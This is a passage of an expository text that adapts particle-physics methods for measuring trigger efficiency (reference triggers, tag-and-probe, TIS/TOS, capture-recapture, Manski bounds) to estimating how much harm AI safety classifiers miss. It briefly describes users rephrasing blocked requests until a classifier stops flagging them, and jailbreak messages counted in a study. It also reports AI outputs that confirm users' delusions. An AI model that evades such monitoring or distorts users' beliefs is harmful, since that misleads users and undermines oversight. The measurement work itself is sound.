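Suppose the reviewers again read all 30,000 flagged conversations, but the company has tested its classifier only on explicit harm, where the efficiency is 95%. If it applies this figure to every case, it estimates the total as 6,900/0.95 = 7,263. If it also knows that the efficiency for indirect harm is 40%, it can weight each explicit case by 1.05 and each indirect case by 2.5.

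| Correction | Calculation | Estimated harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,900 | 6,900 ± 83 |
| One efficiency, from explicit cases | 6,900 / 0.95 | 7,263 ± 87 |
| A separate efficiency for each kind | 5,700 / 0.95 + 1,200 / 0.40 | 9,000 ± 118 |
| True number | | 10,000 |

The separate correction is exactly right for the two kinds of harm it covers, 6,000 explicit and 3,000 indirect cases. But it falls 1,000 short of the total because the classifier never flags the third kind. That shortfall is more than eight times the stated uncertainty of ± 118, which measures only how much the result would vary by chance if the same process produced another ten million conversations and doesn't account for harm that cannot enter the log. For these particular ten million conversations, the chance variation is only about ± 69, so the shortfall is even larger relative to it.

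Dividing by the overall efficiency of 69% would give exactly 10,000, but the company can't get the 69% from its log. If it measured the efficiency on a test set with more indirect harm, such as the earlier mixture at 52.5%, it would estimate 13,143. Lendermann and colleagues warn physicists about the same problem when several triggers contribute to a sample. A single global efficiency is valid only for one selection of events, and physicists have to measure it again if that selection changes.

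The stated uncertainty also leaves out any error in the efficiencies. If the company had found the 40% by testing the classifier on 100 indirect cases, the figure would be uncertain by about 5 percentage points. The estimate for indirect harm would then be 3,000 ± 370, and a larger log would not reduce that uncertainty. CDF physicists accounted for a similar uncertainty in *A Novel in situ Trigger Combination Method*. They had measured efficiency as a function of missing transverse energy, so they checked whether it also depended on other quantities, such as the energies and directions of the jets. The largest deviation changed their totals by 3%, which they quoted as a separate uncertainty. This was about ten times the effect of the statistical errors in their fitted curves.

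Efficiencies that are very low but not zero also cause trouble. Suppose the classifier flags one in 1,000 cases of the third kind and the company knows this. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 cases enters the log, which leaves the estimate at about 9,000 ± 118. There is another 37% chance that exactly one does, and its weight of 1,000 raises the estimate to about 10,000 ± 1,007. By the measure of Bohm and Zech, the 6,901 harmful conversations in that log are equivalent to only about 99 of equal weight. The estimate is still right on average over many such logs, but the company has only one log.

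### Several filters

Many events have to pass more than one filter. The rule in *A Novel in situ Trigger Combination Method* for a chain of trigger stages is to multiply the efficiencies of all the stages and divide by all the prescales. Each efficiency must be conditional, measured only on events that passed the previous stage. CDF's physicists therefore measured the second stage's efficiency on events that had passed the first, and the third's on events that had passed the second.

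Testing each filter on its own can give the wrong efficiency for the chain. Suppose an AI company runs a fast classifier, then a slower one on the conversations the first flags, and each detects 80% of 1,000 harmful conversations when tested alone. Multiplying the two figures gives an efficiency of 64%. If both classifiers miss the same 200 conversations, the second classifier's conditional efficiency is actually 100%, and the company would find 800 cases and correct them to 1,250. If they miss entirely different conversations, the conditional efficiency is 75%, and the company would find 600 cases and correct them to 938.

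Filters can also run in parallel, so that an event is recorded if any of them accepts it. If two independent filters each detect 50% of harmful conversations, the chance that at least one accepts a given harmful conversation is 75%, and the weight is 1.33. If the two always agree, the chance is 50% and the weight is 2. With many triggers, working out the correlations becomes impractical. The CDF physicists avoided this by deciding which trigger to use for each event before checking which had fired. They chose the trigger most likely to accept an event with those properties and ignored the others. This method loses some events but doesn't require knowing the correlations. A company with several classifiers could assign each kind of harm to one classifier and count only the cases that classifier flagged.

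### A screened study of 1.5 million conversations

Researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and other institutions studied how often a conversation with Claude has the potential to "disempower" the user, for example by encouraging false beliefs or taking over personal decisions (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). They drew 1,499,397 conversations at random from a week of consumer traffic in December 2025 and passed them through two filters. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as help with programming. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then graded the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe.

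Among other things, the grader rated the potential for "reality distortion". In a severe case, the AI confirms a user's delusions or provides fabricated information. Sharma and colleagues report severe cases in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. In the terms of the running example, the flag rate was 7.35% and the purity for this kind of harm was about 1%. The reported 0.076% is their product, so it is a lower bound on the true rate if the grader made no mistakes.

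According to the paper's main text, the screen kept almost 90% of conversations with any moderate or severe problem. To measure this, as the appendix describes, the researchers ran both the screen and the full grading on 5,000 conversations on which users had left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The screen dropped 12.07% of the conversations in which Opus found a moderate or severe problem, counting three kinds of distortion and four "amplifying factors", such as emotional attachment to the AI. For the three kinds of distortion alone, the figure was 11.70%.

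The published rates appear to be uncorrected. Sharma and colleagues mention no adjustment for cases the screen missed, and they apply the 0.076% directly to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day to get 76,000 severe cases. Dividing by 0.9 would raise the rate to 0.084%, or 84,000 cases a day. Dividing by 88.3%, the figure for the three kinds of distortion, would raise it to 0.086%. Either correction is considerably larger than the statistical uncertainty on 1,140 cases, which is about 3%.

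But this correction may be wrong for severe cases. The 88.3% figure combines moderate and severe cases, and moderate ones are much more common. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, moderate reality distortion occurred in about 1 in 245 conversations and severe in 1 in 1,300. The screen also missed fewer cases at higher severity. If it kept 97% of severe cases, for example, the corrected rate would be 0.078%, close to the published rate.

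The validation sample was too small to settle this. At a rate of 0.076%, 5,000 conversations would contain about four severe cases of reality distortion. Even if the rate were ten times higher among rated conversations, there would be about 38. A screen that caught all 38 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 8%.

Rated conversations also differ from ordinary ones, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. The screen passed 21.6% of the rated conversations but only 7.35% of the main sample, which confirms the difference. Its efficiency for severe cases in ordinary traffic could be higher or lower than in the rated sample. The researchers could have checked this by having Opus grade a random sample of the 1,389,164 conversations that the screen dropped.

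The 88.3% measures agreement with Opus, which can itself be wrong. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the screen may reduce false positives by removing irrelevant conversations before Opus sees them, though they did not test this. If they are right, some of the cases the screen "missed" were harmless conversations that Opus would have graded wrongly, and dividing by 0.883 would add them back to the count.

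Dividing by 0.9 probably overcorrects the severe rate, though this is somewhat uncertain because rated conversations differ from ordinary ones. The study's broad finding that severe reality distortion occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations holds either way, since the screen would have to have missed 24% of severe cases for the true rate to reach 0.1%.

The log would be much less suitable for other questions, such as how often users attempt misuse. The researchers instructed the screen to drop these attempts, including requests for dangerous or illegal content, because they did not think Claude should empower users with harmful aims. The efficiency for recording misuse in the 110,233 conversations would therefore be close to zero, and the 88.3% would not apply.

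### Four premises

The weighted sum gives the true number, apart from chance, if four premises hold:

1. The efficiency comes from events like those being corrected. ATLAS physicists took this seriously in *Measurement of J/ψ-jet correlations in pp and Pb+Pb collisions*. They had measured the efficiency of a muon trigger in collisions between protons, and before using it for collisions between lead nuclei, they measured how it changed with how nearly head-on the nuclei had collided.
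2. The efficiency is nowhere zero. Physicists often meet this premise by narrowing the claim, so that they report a number only for the kinds of event that their trigger can accept. In the running example, the company could correctly report 9,000 cases of explicit and indirect harm, but not 9,000 cases of harm.
3. The labels of harm are right. On 350 ratings, Opus 4.5 chose the same grade as a human 74% of the time and was within one grade 96% of the time. That may not be good enough for a rare class next to a common one. If Opus graded one in 20 moderate cases of reality distortion as severe, these mistakes alone would make up about a quarter of the 0.076%.
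4. The filter leaves what it measures unchanged. A trigger meets this premise because the collision is over before the electronics react. A classifier that blocks a harmful answer changes the conversation, and the user may then rephrase the request until the classifier no longer flags it.

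## Measuring efficiency from events that were themselves selected

The first premise is hard to meet because the denominator of an efficiency should include events that the experiment never recorded. ROOT's *Efficiency Calculation*, a tutorial for software that many particle physicists use to analyse data, illustrates the problem with a muon trigger. Dividing the number of muons that fired the trigger by the number of all muons in the data gives too high an efficiency if events were recorded only when that trigger fired. Every recorded event then contains at least one muon that fired it, and the events in which no muon did are missing from the denominator.

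Physicists avoid this problem by using events that were recorded for some other reason and counting how many of them the trigger accepted and how many it rejected. The resulting efficiency is correct if the trigger is as likely to accept these events as the ones whose count the physicists want to correct.

### A reference trigger

ATLAS has a trigger for missing transverse momentum, the quantity that CDF called missing transverse energy. The first stage of this trigger relies only on the calorimeters, the parts of the detector that absorb particles and measure their energy. According to *Performance of the missing transverse momentum triggers for the ATLAS detector* (2020), physicists measured its efficiency as follows:

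1. They took events that a different trigger had recorded because they contained two muons.
2. They kept the events in which the combined mass of the muons was close to that of the Z boson, a heavy particle that sometimes decays into two muons.
3. They calculated the momentum of each pair across the beam. Muons leave little energy in the calorimeters, so to the trigger under study this momentum looks as if it were missing.
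4. For each value of this momentum, they divided the number of events in which the missing-momentum trigger had also fired by the number of all events.

With a nominal threshold of 50 GeV, the efficiency was about 90% at 150 GeV. The muon trigger is a good *reference trigger* because it depends mainly on the muon chambers, so a bad calorimeter measurement has little effect on whether it records the event. The physicists calculated the efficiency separately at each momentum, so it doesn't matter that the muon trigger records some momenta more often than others.

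ATLAS uses the same pair of triggers the other way round. Z decays produce too few muons above about 100 GeV for a precise efficiency measurement. *Performance of the ATLAS muon triggers in Run 2* (2020) therefore measures the efficiency of the muon triggers for these muons on events that the missing-momentum trigger recorded.

A reference trigger can also be a looser version of the trigger under study. Physicists run it with a large prescale and check what share of its events the stricter trigger accepts. They can measure the looser trigger against an even looser one, and so on until they reach events recorded at random. *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3* calls this the bootstrap method and lists it as one of the two typical ways to measure an efficiency in data. An AI company could do something similar by keeping, for example, one in 100 of the conversations that score just below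 its threshold. The company could then estimate how many harmful conversations score just below the threshold, but not how many score far below it.

### Tag-and-probe

The other typical method uses events that had two chances to fire the trigger, such as the Z boson decays behind the 70% plateau of the ATLAS muon trigger. *Performance of the ATLAS muon triggers in Run 2* describes the procedure, called *tag-and-probe*:

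1. Select events with two muons of opposite charge and a combined mass within 10 GeV of the Z boson's, which is 91.2 GeV. Few other processes produce such pairs.
2. Find a muon that has a momentum above 28 GeV and matches an object that fired the trigger. This muon is the tag, and it accounts for the event being in the data.
3. Treat the other muon as the probe, and check whether it fired the trigger too.
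4. Divide the number of probes that fired the trigger by the number of all probes. If both muons qualify as tags, use each in turn as the probe for the other.

Suppose that 1,000 Z bosons decay into two muons and the trigger detects each muon with 70% probability. Both muons fire the trigger in 490 events, only one does in 420, and neither does in 90. The experiment records 910 events with 1,820 muons, of which 1,400 fired the trigger, so the student's calculation gives 77%. With tag-and-probe, each of the 1,400 muons that fired the trigger serves as a tag. The other muon also fired it in 980 of these cases, and 980/1,400 gives the correct 70%, unaffected by the 90 lost events.

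The 70% plateau in ATLAS applies only to the middle section of the detector. At the two ends, where the trigger chambers have fewer gaps, the efficiency levels off at about 90%. For muons below about 10 GeV, physicists measure the efficiency with decays of the J/ψ instead of the Z. Using J/ψ decays, CMS measured efficiencies of 97.1% for its first stage, 99.1% for its software stage, and 96.2 ± 0.2% for the two together.

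The calculation assumes that the two muons fire the trigger independently, which is not quite true. Muons from a Z boson tend to fly off in opposite directions, and the ATLAS detector has a repeating, symmetrical layout, so if the tag passes through a well-covered part of the detector, the probe probably does too. The measured efficiency is then too high, because muons that pass through gaps tend to do so in pairs, and neither muon triggers a recording of the event. ATLAS physicists estimate this effect by leaving out pairs that are almost exactly back to back, recalculating the efficiency, and counting the difference as an uncertainty. All such uncertainties together came to less than 1% of the efficiency.

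### LHCb's method and the counting of animals

LHCb studies many particles that don't come with a convenient twin. But b quarks are produced in pairs, so an event with one particle of interest usually contains another particle with a b quark, and either of them may fire the trigger. Albrecht and colleagues describe how physicists use this. They call the decay they want to study the signal, and sort the recorded decays into overlapping categories:

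- *TOS*, "triggered on signal": the signal alone was enough to fire the trigger.
- *TIS*, "triggered independently of signal": the rest of the event was enough.
- *TISTOS*: both of these are true.

To sort the decays, software compares the detector signals, or hits, that fired the trigger with those that belong to the decay. In the two main tracking detectors, at least 70% of the trigger's hits must belong to the decay for TOS, and less than 1% for TIS. In a few events, neither the decay nor the rest of the event would have fired the trigger alone, but the two together did. The method can't measure the efficiency for these events, which made up only 0.5% in one earlier study of b decays.

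Write N(TIS), N(TOS) and N(both) for the numbers of decays in the three categories. The calculation then runs:

1. The TIS decays would be in the data whatever the signal had done, so they can serve as the reference sample. The share of them that are also TOS estimates the efficiency for triggering on the signal: efficiency(TOS) = N(both) / N(TIS).
2. The total number of signal decays, recorded or not, is the number of TOS decays divided by that efficiency: total = N(TIS) × N(TOS) / N(both).
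3. The efficiency of the trigger as a whole is the number of all recorded signal decays divided by this total.

Ecologists call the formula in the second step the Lincoln–Petersen formula and use it to count animals, a method known as capture–recapture. Suppose they catch 200 fish in a lake, mark them and let them go. Later they catch 150 fish and find marks on 30. Since 20% of the second catch has marks, the first catch was presumably about 20% of all the fish, so the lake holds about 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000 fish, most of which were never caught.

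The formula requires that a fish caught once is as likely as any other to appear in the second catch. If bolder fish swim into nets more easily, both catches will contain too many of them, so the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too small.

TIS samples at LHCb have a bias similar to the one caused by bold fish. Albrecht and colleagues compared simulated B⁺ decays in the TIS category with a sample that no trigger had selected, and found that the TIS decays had higher transverse momentum. *The LHCb Trigger and its Performance in 2011* (2012) reports the same for D⁺ mesons in real data and explains why. The momenta of the two heavy quarks in a pair are correlated, and the decay of the second quark usually puts an event into the TIS category. If that quark had enough momentum to fire the trigger, the signal probably had high momentum too and was easier to detect than an average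 decay. The efficiency measured from the TIS sample is therefore too high.

To correct for this, physicists divide the decays into small bins, for instance by transverse momentum, apply the formula in each bin, and add up the totals. Within a narrow bin all decays have about the same momentum, so momentum can no longer create a correlation between the two ways of triggering. Albrecht and colleagues report that as the bins get narrower, the result approaches the true efficiency, which they can check in simulated events.

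But narrow bins contain few events, and N(both) is usually the smallest count. Albrecht and colleagues advise repeating the calculation with half or double the number of bins and treating the change as an uncertainty. Binning also helps only if physicists choose the right variable. For example, a D meson can come straight from the collision or from the decay of a particle with a b quark. In the second case, the other products of that decay may fire the trigger, which puts too many such D mesons in the TIS sample. Binning by momentum doesn't remove this effect, so the 2012 paper also gives efficiencies as a function of the particle's lifetime. *The LHCb prompt charm triggers* (2013) uses the TOS efficiency only to compare triggers, not as an absolute efficiency.

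### A second detector in the running example

An AI company can apply the same formula if it has a second method of finding harmful conversations, such as a classifier of a different design or user reports. The company has to keep the conversations that the second method finds even if the first classifier did not flag them, and its graders have to read both sets.

Suppose that in the running example the second detector catches 50% of explicit harm, 10% of indirect harm and none of the third kind. Suppose also that within each kind the second detector and the classifier catch conversations independently of each other, and that the graders have removed all the false flags. In the first row of the table, for example, both detectors caught 2,850 conversations, which is 50% of the 5,700 that the classifier caught.

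| Kind of harm | True number | Caught by the classifier | Caught by the second detector | Caught by both | Estimated efficiency of the classifier | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 6,000 | 5,700 | 3,000 | 2,850 | 95% | 6,000 |
| Indirect | 3,000 | 1,200 | 300 | 120 | 40% | 3,000 |
| Never flagged | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| All kinds pooled | 10,000 | 6,900 | 3,300 | 2,970 | 90% | 7,667 |

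If the company pools all kinds of harm, it finds that the classifier caught 2,970 of the 3,300 cases in the reference sample. It therefore estimates an efficiency of 90%, when the true figure is 69%, and a total of 6,900 × 3,300 / 2,970 = 7,667 cases. The estimates are wrong for the same reason as at LHCb. Explicit harm makes up 60% of all harm but 91% of what the second detector catches, and the classifier is also best at catching explicit harm. Together, the two detectors found 7,230 different cases, so the estimated total implies that both missed only 437, when they actually missed 2,770.

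If the company applies the formula to each kind separately, it gets the right efficiencies, 95% and 40%, and a total of 9,000. The total still omits the last 1,000 cases, because neither detector can find them.

The separate calculation gives the better estimate but has the larger uncertainty, so a company that compared only the uncertainties would choose the pooled estimate. That estimate is 7,667 ± 94 and the separate one is 9,000 ± 223, using the error formula that Albrecht and colleagues give. Almost all of the larger uncertainty comes from indirect harm, where the efficiency was measured from only 300 cases in the reference sample.

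Pooling can also give too high a total. Suppose the second detector is user reports, and users report 10% of explicit harm and 50% of indirect harm, perhaps because those who receive explicit material often asked for it. The reference sample then has 2,100 cases, of which the classifier caught 1,170. The estimated efficiency is 56% and the estimated total is 12,385. Calculating each kind separately again gives 9,000. The pooled total is too low if the two detectors tend to catch the same cases and too high if they tend to catch different ones. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will probably have similar weaknesses, so their pooled total is more likely to be too low.

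The formula works without bins if either of the two detectors is equally good at finding all kinds of harm. For example, if the second detector caught 33% of each kind, including the third, it would find 3,300 cases. The classifier would have caught 2,277 of these, or 69%, and the estimated total would be exactly 10,000. But a detector that looks for signs of harm will rarely find every kind equally well.

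### Bins that miss the correlation

In the example, the company knew to separate explicit from indirect harm. Suppose instead that it sorted the conversations by topic, and that every topic contained the three kinds of harm in the same proportions. The formula would give an efficiency of 90% in every topic, and the total would still be 7,667, because the correlation lies within the topics.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tests how well sorting by topic corrects a related problem: estimating what share of a language model's answers are good when only a few users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and dissatisfied users do so more often. The simplest version of the method assumes that selection is "ignorable" within a topic, meaning that whether a user rates an answer does not depend on whether the answer was good. One can then take the share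 of positive ratings in each topic and average these shares, weighting each by how common the topic is among all conversations.

They needed data in which the right answer was known, so they took 20,000 answers that GPT-4 had already scored, treated its scores as the truth and simulated the users' feedback. Software sorted about half of the answers into 18 topics, and the researchers dropped the rest, which fit no topic well. In the main test, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, depending on the topic. The true share of good answers was 62.5%.

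| Method | Estimate | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the ratings | 26.2% | 36 |
| Correction by topic | 36.4% | 26 |
| Correction by topic, with outside assumptions about response rates | 54.8% | 8 |

Correcting by topic removed less than a third of the error. The 95% intervals were misleadingly narrow, typically about 6 points wide, and none contained the true value in 50 runs of the simulation. When the researchers set satisfied and dissatisfied users to respond equally often within each topic, the same method was less than one point off. The method therefore worked, but sorting by topic could not correct a bias caused by different response rates among satisfied and dissatisfied users within the same topic.

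The feedback also contains too little information to fix the problem. For each topic, we know how many users responded and how many responses were positive, but we don't know three things: the share of good answers and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Many combinations of these fit the data equally well. Morandi and Viswanathan got closer to the truth by assuming that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, with a fairly wide margin around both figures. The 95% interval then ran from 38% to 72%, and similar intervals contained the true value in all 50 repetitions.

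They argue that an operator can get the necessary facts from its feedback channel. This seems doubtful for the second figure, because the ratio of negative to positive ratings depends on how good the answers are as well as on who responds. Their assumptions were also close to the values they used in the simulation, so the method would probably do worse for an operator whose assumptions were less accurate.

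A company that uses two detectors has a similar shortage of information. It has only three counts: the cases only the classifier caught, those only the second detector caught, and those both caught. The formula uses all three to find three unknowns, the two efficiencies and the total, which leaves no data to test whether the detectors are independent. If the detectors in the example had shared 200 cases of indirect harm instead of 120, the formula would have given a total of 1,800 such cases instead of 3,000, and the company would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

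A third detector would let the company check whether independence fits the data, because three detectors give seven counts for four unknowns. The company could also bin by other variables, such as severity, language or conversation length, and see whether the total changes. If finer bins keep raising the total, the earlier bins probably missed part of the correlation. If the total stays the same, that is reassuring but not proof, since binning by the wrong variable also leaves it unchanged.

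### Detectors that look for different things

A study of rude and manipulative users shows why two detectors can rarely agree and still be far from independent. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, examined 1.5 million messages that people had sent to 25 language models, mostly on a public site for comparing models, to find out how often users mistreat the AI. The events here are users' messages rather than harmful outputs, but the problem of counting them is the same.

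One of their detectors was a list of word patterns for insults, threats and attempts to pressure the model. The other was OpenAI's moderation classifier, from which they used the harassment and hate categories. The word list flagged 31,755 messages and the classifier flagged 16,484, but only 3,240 messages were flagged by both. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.12.

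Putting these counts into the Lincoln–Petersen formula gives about 161,600 messages, or 10.8% of the total, which is far too high. When Zeng and colleagues had a language model check samples of the flagged messages, it found that most were not mistreatment. Only 8% of the messages flagged by the classifier alone were aimed at the assistant. Most of the others asked it to write something toxic, such as a racist joke. The overlap was small mainly because the two detectors picked up different things, but a small overlap raises the formula's estimate of how many messages both missed.

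The checks can be used to remove the false flags, at least roughly. About 39.5% of the messages that only the word list flagged were genuine, as were 35% of those that both detectors flagged. This leaves about 12,400 genuine cases for the word list and 2,200 for the classifier, including about 1,130 that both flagged. Together these cases make up 0.90% of all messages, the rate that Zeng and colleagues report. The formula now gives a total of about 24,100, or 1.6%, which implies that the two detectors missed about 10,700 cases, or 0.7% of the messages that neither flagged.

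Zeng and colleagues also looked at 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four missed cases. With so few messages, the true share could be anywhere from 5.5% to 31%, but even 5.5% is more than seven times what the formula implies. The comparison is rough because the 29 messages may not be representative and were judged by a broader definition of mistreatment. But the difference is in the direction one would expect if both detectors find blatant wording more easily than polite or indirect wording. Kappa could not have revealed this because it measures agreement over all 1.5 million messages, most of which are harmless, while the formula is valid only if the detectors are independent among the genuine cases.

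### Repeated harm within one conversation

A company without a second detector could use conversations with two harmful outputs the way physicists use Z boson decays. If the classifier scores each output separately, one flagged output can serve as the tag. The grader then reads the rest of the conversation, finds the other harmful output and checks whether the classifier flagged it too.

This works only if the company keeps the whole conversation, not just the flagged output. *Data-driven efficiencies of the LHCb High Level Trigger in Run 3* (Scarabotto, Gooding and Albrecht, 2024) describes a similar problem in LHCb's latest run. To save space, the second software stage now often stores only the particles that led to its decision. All the stored candidates are then TOS by default, so the physicists had to redefine the method using the selection stage before the one they want to measure.

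Tag-and-probe also assumes that how easy the probe is to detect doesn't depend on the tag. Suppose that each of the 10,000 harmful conversations in the running example contains two harmful outputs of the same kind, and that the classifier flags 95%, 40% or 0% of the single outputs, depending on the kind. Explicit harm then provides 11,400 tags and 10,830 flagged probes, and indirect harm provides 2,400 tags and 960 flagged probes. The third kind is never flagged, so it provides no tags. The pooled efficiency is 11,790/13,800, or 85%, instead of the true 69%. Calculating the efficiency separately for each kind again gives the correct 95% and 40%.

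Even within one kind of harm, two outputs from the same conversation may be very similar. Suppose that in a third of the conversations with indirect harm, the second output nearly repeats the first, so the classifier always treats them the same way. The probes then give an efficiency of 60% instead of 40%. With 1,200 flagged conversations in the running example, the company would estimate 2,000 cases of indirect harm instead of 3,000.

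The messages that Zeng and colleagues studied suggest that such repetition is common. Of the flagged messages, 37.4% exactly duplicated an earlier flagged message in the data. The 6,403 flagged jailbreak messages, which try to get a model to ignore its rules, contained only 2,199 distinct texts. Hostility also persisted within conversations. If the word list had flagged one message, the odds that it would flag the user's next message were about 27 times higher, and for the moderation classifier they were about 45 times higher. Harmful outputs need not follow the same pattern, but they often respond to such messages.

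The company could leave out pairs of nearly identical outputs and see how much the efficiency changes, as ATLAS does with back-to-back muons. Conversations that contain only one harmful output would be harder to deal with. A muon from a Z boson is like any other muon with the same momentum and direction, so ATLAS can apply the efficiency it measures with Z bosons to muons from other sources. But a user who gets two harmful answers in one conversation may be more persistent, or more open about what they want, than a user who gets one and leaves.

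### Planted test cases

A company can avoid the unknown denominator by creating the events itself. It writes conversations with harmful outputs, sends them through the classifier along with ordinary traffic and counts how many the classifier flags. Since it knows how many it planted, it doesn't need a second detector or have to assume independence. If it plants 1,000 explicit and 1,000 indirect cases that are just like the real ones, it measures detection efficiencies of 95% and 40%, each with an uncertainty of less than two percentage points. The corrected total is then 9,000 ± 171, which is somewhat more precise than the estimate using the second detector.

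The weakness of this method is that planted cases may not resemble real ones. Suppose the planted cases of indirect harm are a little too obvious, and the classifier flags 50% of them instead of 40%. The company would then estimate 2,400 indirect cases instead of 3,000, and planting more cases of the same sort would not correct the error. Cases copied from the company's log of flagged outputs would be worse, because the classifier has already flagged all of them.

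Physicists also have to use stand-ins when the events they want are rare or may not exist. CMS has triggers for hypothetical long-lived particles that would decay inside its muon chambers and leave a dense cluster of hits. Hardly any known process produces such clusters in all the chambers, so *High Multiplicity Trigger for Long-Lived Particles in CMS detector* (2026) measures the first-stage efficiency with clusters from muons that radiate energy as they cross the detector. A separate single-muon trigger recorded these stand-in events and served as the reference trigger.

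Simulated collisions are the closest thing in physics to planted cases, and physicists have checked them against real data in detail. *Performance of the ATLAS muon triggers in Run 2* reports the measured efficiency as a percentage of the simulated one. These are the figures for 2017, with three different sources of muons:

| Source of the muons | Middle of the detector | Ends of the detector |
|---|---|---|
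| Z bosons | 86.8% | 98.6% |
| W bosons with jets | 86.8% | 96.6% |
| Pairs of top quarks | 86.9% | 96.7% |

In the middle of the detector, the simulation overestimated the trigger efficiency, partly because gas leaks had disabled some of the real trigger chambers. ATLAS physicists correct for this by multiplying the simulated efficiency by the ratio in the table, which they call a scale factor. LHCb does the same for rare decays, measuring the ratio with a common decay that is as similar as possible and applying it to the simulation of the rare one.

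A company could calculate scale factors for its planted cases. If the classifier flags 50% of planted indirect cases but only 40% of real ones, as measured with a second detector, the scale factor is 0.8. A rarer type of harm might have too few real cases to measure separately. If the classifier flags 60% of planted cases of that type, the company could multiply this by 0.8 to get 48%. With 480 confirmed cases of that type, its estimate would rise from 800 to 1,000.

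The ATLAS figures show when such a transfer is justified. In the middle of the detector, the ratio is the same for all three sources, because the broken chambers affect a muon in the same way wherever it came from. But the 87% measured there would be wrong for the ends of the detector, where the equipment is different and the simulation was nearly right. A company would have to know whether two types of harm are more like two sources of muons or two parts of the detector. If its planted cases are too easy to catch because their wording is too direct, the scale factor might apply across topics where people use similar indirect wording. It probably would not apply to harm in another language, or to harm spread over many innocent-looking requests.

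## Harmful outputs the classifier never flags

The second premise of the weighted sum, that the efficiency is nowhere zero, fails in the running example, so the corrected total of 9,000 cases omits the third kind of harm. That kind lies in the classifier's *zero-efficiency region*, the kinds of event that it never selects. A company can't work out from the rest of its log how much harm lies there, as a comparison of two imaginary companies proves.

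### Two companies with the same log

Company A has the traffic of the running example, including 99,000 harmless conversations on subjects that the classifier never flags. Company B has the same classifier and traffic, except that its 99,000 conversations on those subjects contain harmful outputs of the third kind.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, explicit | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Harmful, indirect | 3,000 | 3,000 |
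| Harmful, never flagged | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990,000 | 9,891,000 |
| **True rate** | **0.1%** | **1.09%** |
| Confirmed harm in the log | 6,900 | 6,900 |
| False flags in the log | 23,100 | 23,100 |
| Deleted conversations | 9,970,000 | 9,970,000 |

The proof has three steps:

1. The classifier flags none of the 99,000 conversations at either company. The two logs therefore contain the same 30,000 conversations with the same scores, and both companies have deleted the same number.
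2. Every correction, whether it uses weights, bins or a turn-on curve, is a calculation from the log and these counts. The same input gives the same result for both companies.
3. The true rates differ by 0.99 percentage points, so the result must be wrong for at least one company, by at least half of that difference.

Statisticians say that the true rate is *not identified*, meaning that more than one value would fit even an infinitely large log. With ten times as much traffic, each company would get a more precise estimate of 0.09% but still not know which of the two companies it was. Better tests of the classifier on explicit and indirect harm wouldn't help, and neither would a second detector that also misses the third kind of harm.

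The missing condition is called *positivity* or *overlap*. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin gave it its standard form in a 1983 paper on estimating the effect of a treatment that was not assigned at random. It requires that every kind of patient have some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. If doctors never give a drug to pregnant patients, no weighting of the other patients will show how it would affect pregnant ones. A log needs only the first half of this condition, that every kind of event has some chance of being recorded, because events that are always recorded cause no problem.

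Whether positivity holds depends on how one groups the events. It holds for all harmful conversations taken together, which have an efficiency of 69%. Dividing by that figure works because the recorded cases then also represent the third kind, but calculating it requires already knowing that the third kind makes up 10% of the harm. ATLAS physicists have such knowledge about the gaps in their muon trigger. Muons from different sources hit the gaps about equally often, so dividing by the 70% plateau also accounts for the muons lost there. Nobody has found a comparable regularity in harmful outputs.

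### What the log allows without further assumptions

The company can still calculate the lowest and highest true rates that its data allow. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind around 1990. Let h be the share of unflagged conversations that are harmful. Then:

true rate = flag rate × purity + (1 − flag rate) × h

In the running example, this is 0.069% + 99.7% × h. The company has deleted the unflagged conversations, so h could be anything from 0 to 1.

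| Harmful share of unflagged conversations (h) | True rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069% |
| 0.031% (the running example) | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.17% |
| 1% | 1.07% |
| 23% | 23% |
| 100% | 99.77% |

Without further assumptions, the true rate is therefore between 0.069% and 99.77%. The upper limit is below 100% because graders confirmed that 23,100 flagged conversations are harmless.

The upper limit is implausible because customers would notice if almost every answer were harmful, but that evidence comes from outside the log. A milder assumption is that unflagged conversations are harmful no more often than flagged ones, which should be true of any classifier that does better than chance. This assumption lowers the upper limit to 23%, the purity of the log, which is still 230 times the true rate.

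Knowing the efficiencies for explicit and indirect harm raises the lower limit from 0.069% to 0.09%, but the upper limit stays at 99.77% because all the remaining unflagged conversations could still contain the third kind of harm. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much either, because the distance between the limits equals the unflagged share of the traffic. If the classifier flagged 10% of all conversations and people read every one, the limits would still be 90 percentage points apart. Reading a small random sample of the unflagged conversations would narrow the range with far less work.

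### How physicists limit their claims

The proof applies to particle detectors too, and physicists usually respond by narrowing their claims. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes a search for unknown heavy particles that decay into two jets. The analysis used only pairs of jets with a combined mass above 1,455 GeV, where the triggers are fully efficient. It found no significant excess, so the physicists set upper limits on how often particles of several specified types are produced. These limits don't apply to a particle of 500 GeV, which could exist without contradicting the result.

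Lendermann and colleagues use terminology that reflects the same restriction. They call the cross section calculated from the sum of the weights "visible" (a cross section measures how often a process occurs for a given amount of collision data). The true cross section requires further corrections, for instance for particles that miss the detector. They also suggest choosing a boundary for each trigger, such as the energy at which its efficiency reaches 10%, and discarding events below it even if the trigger recorded them.

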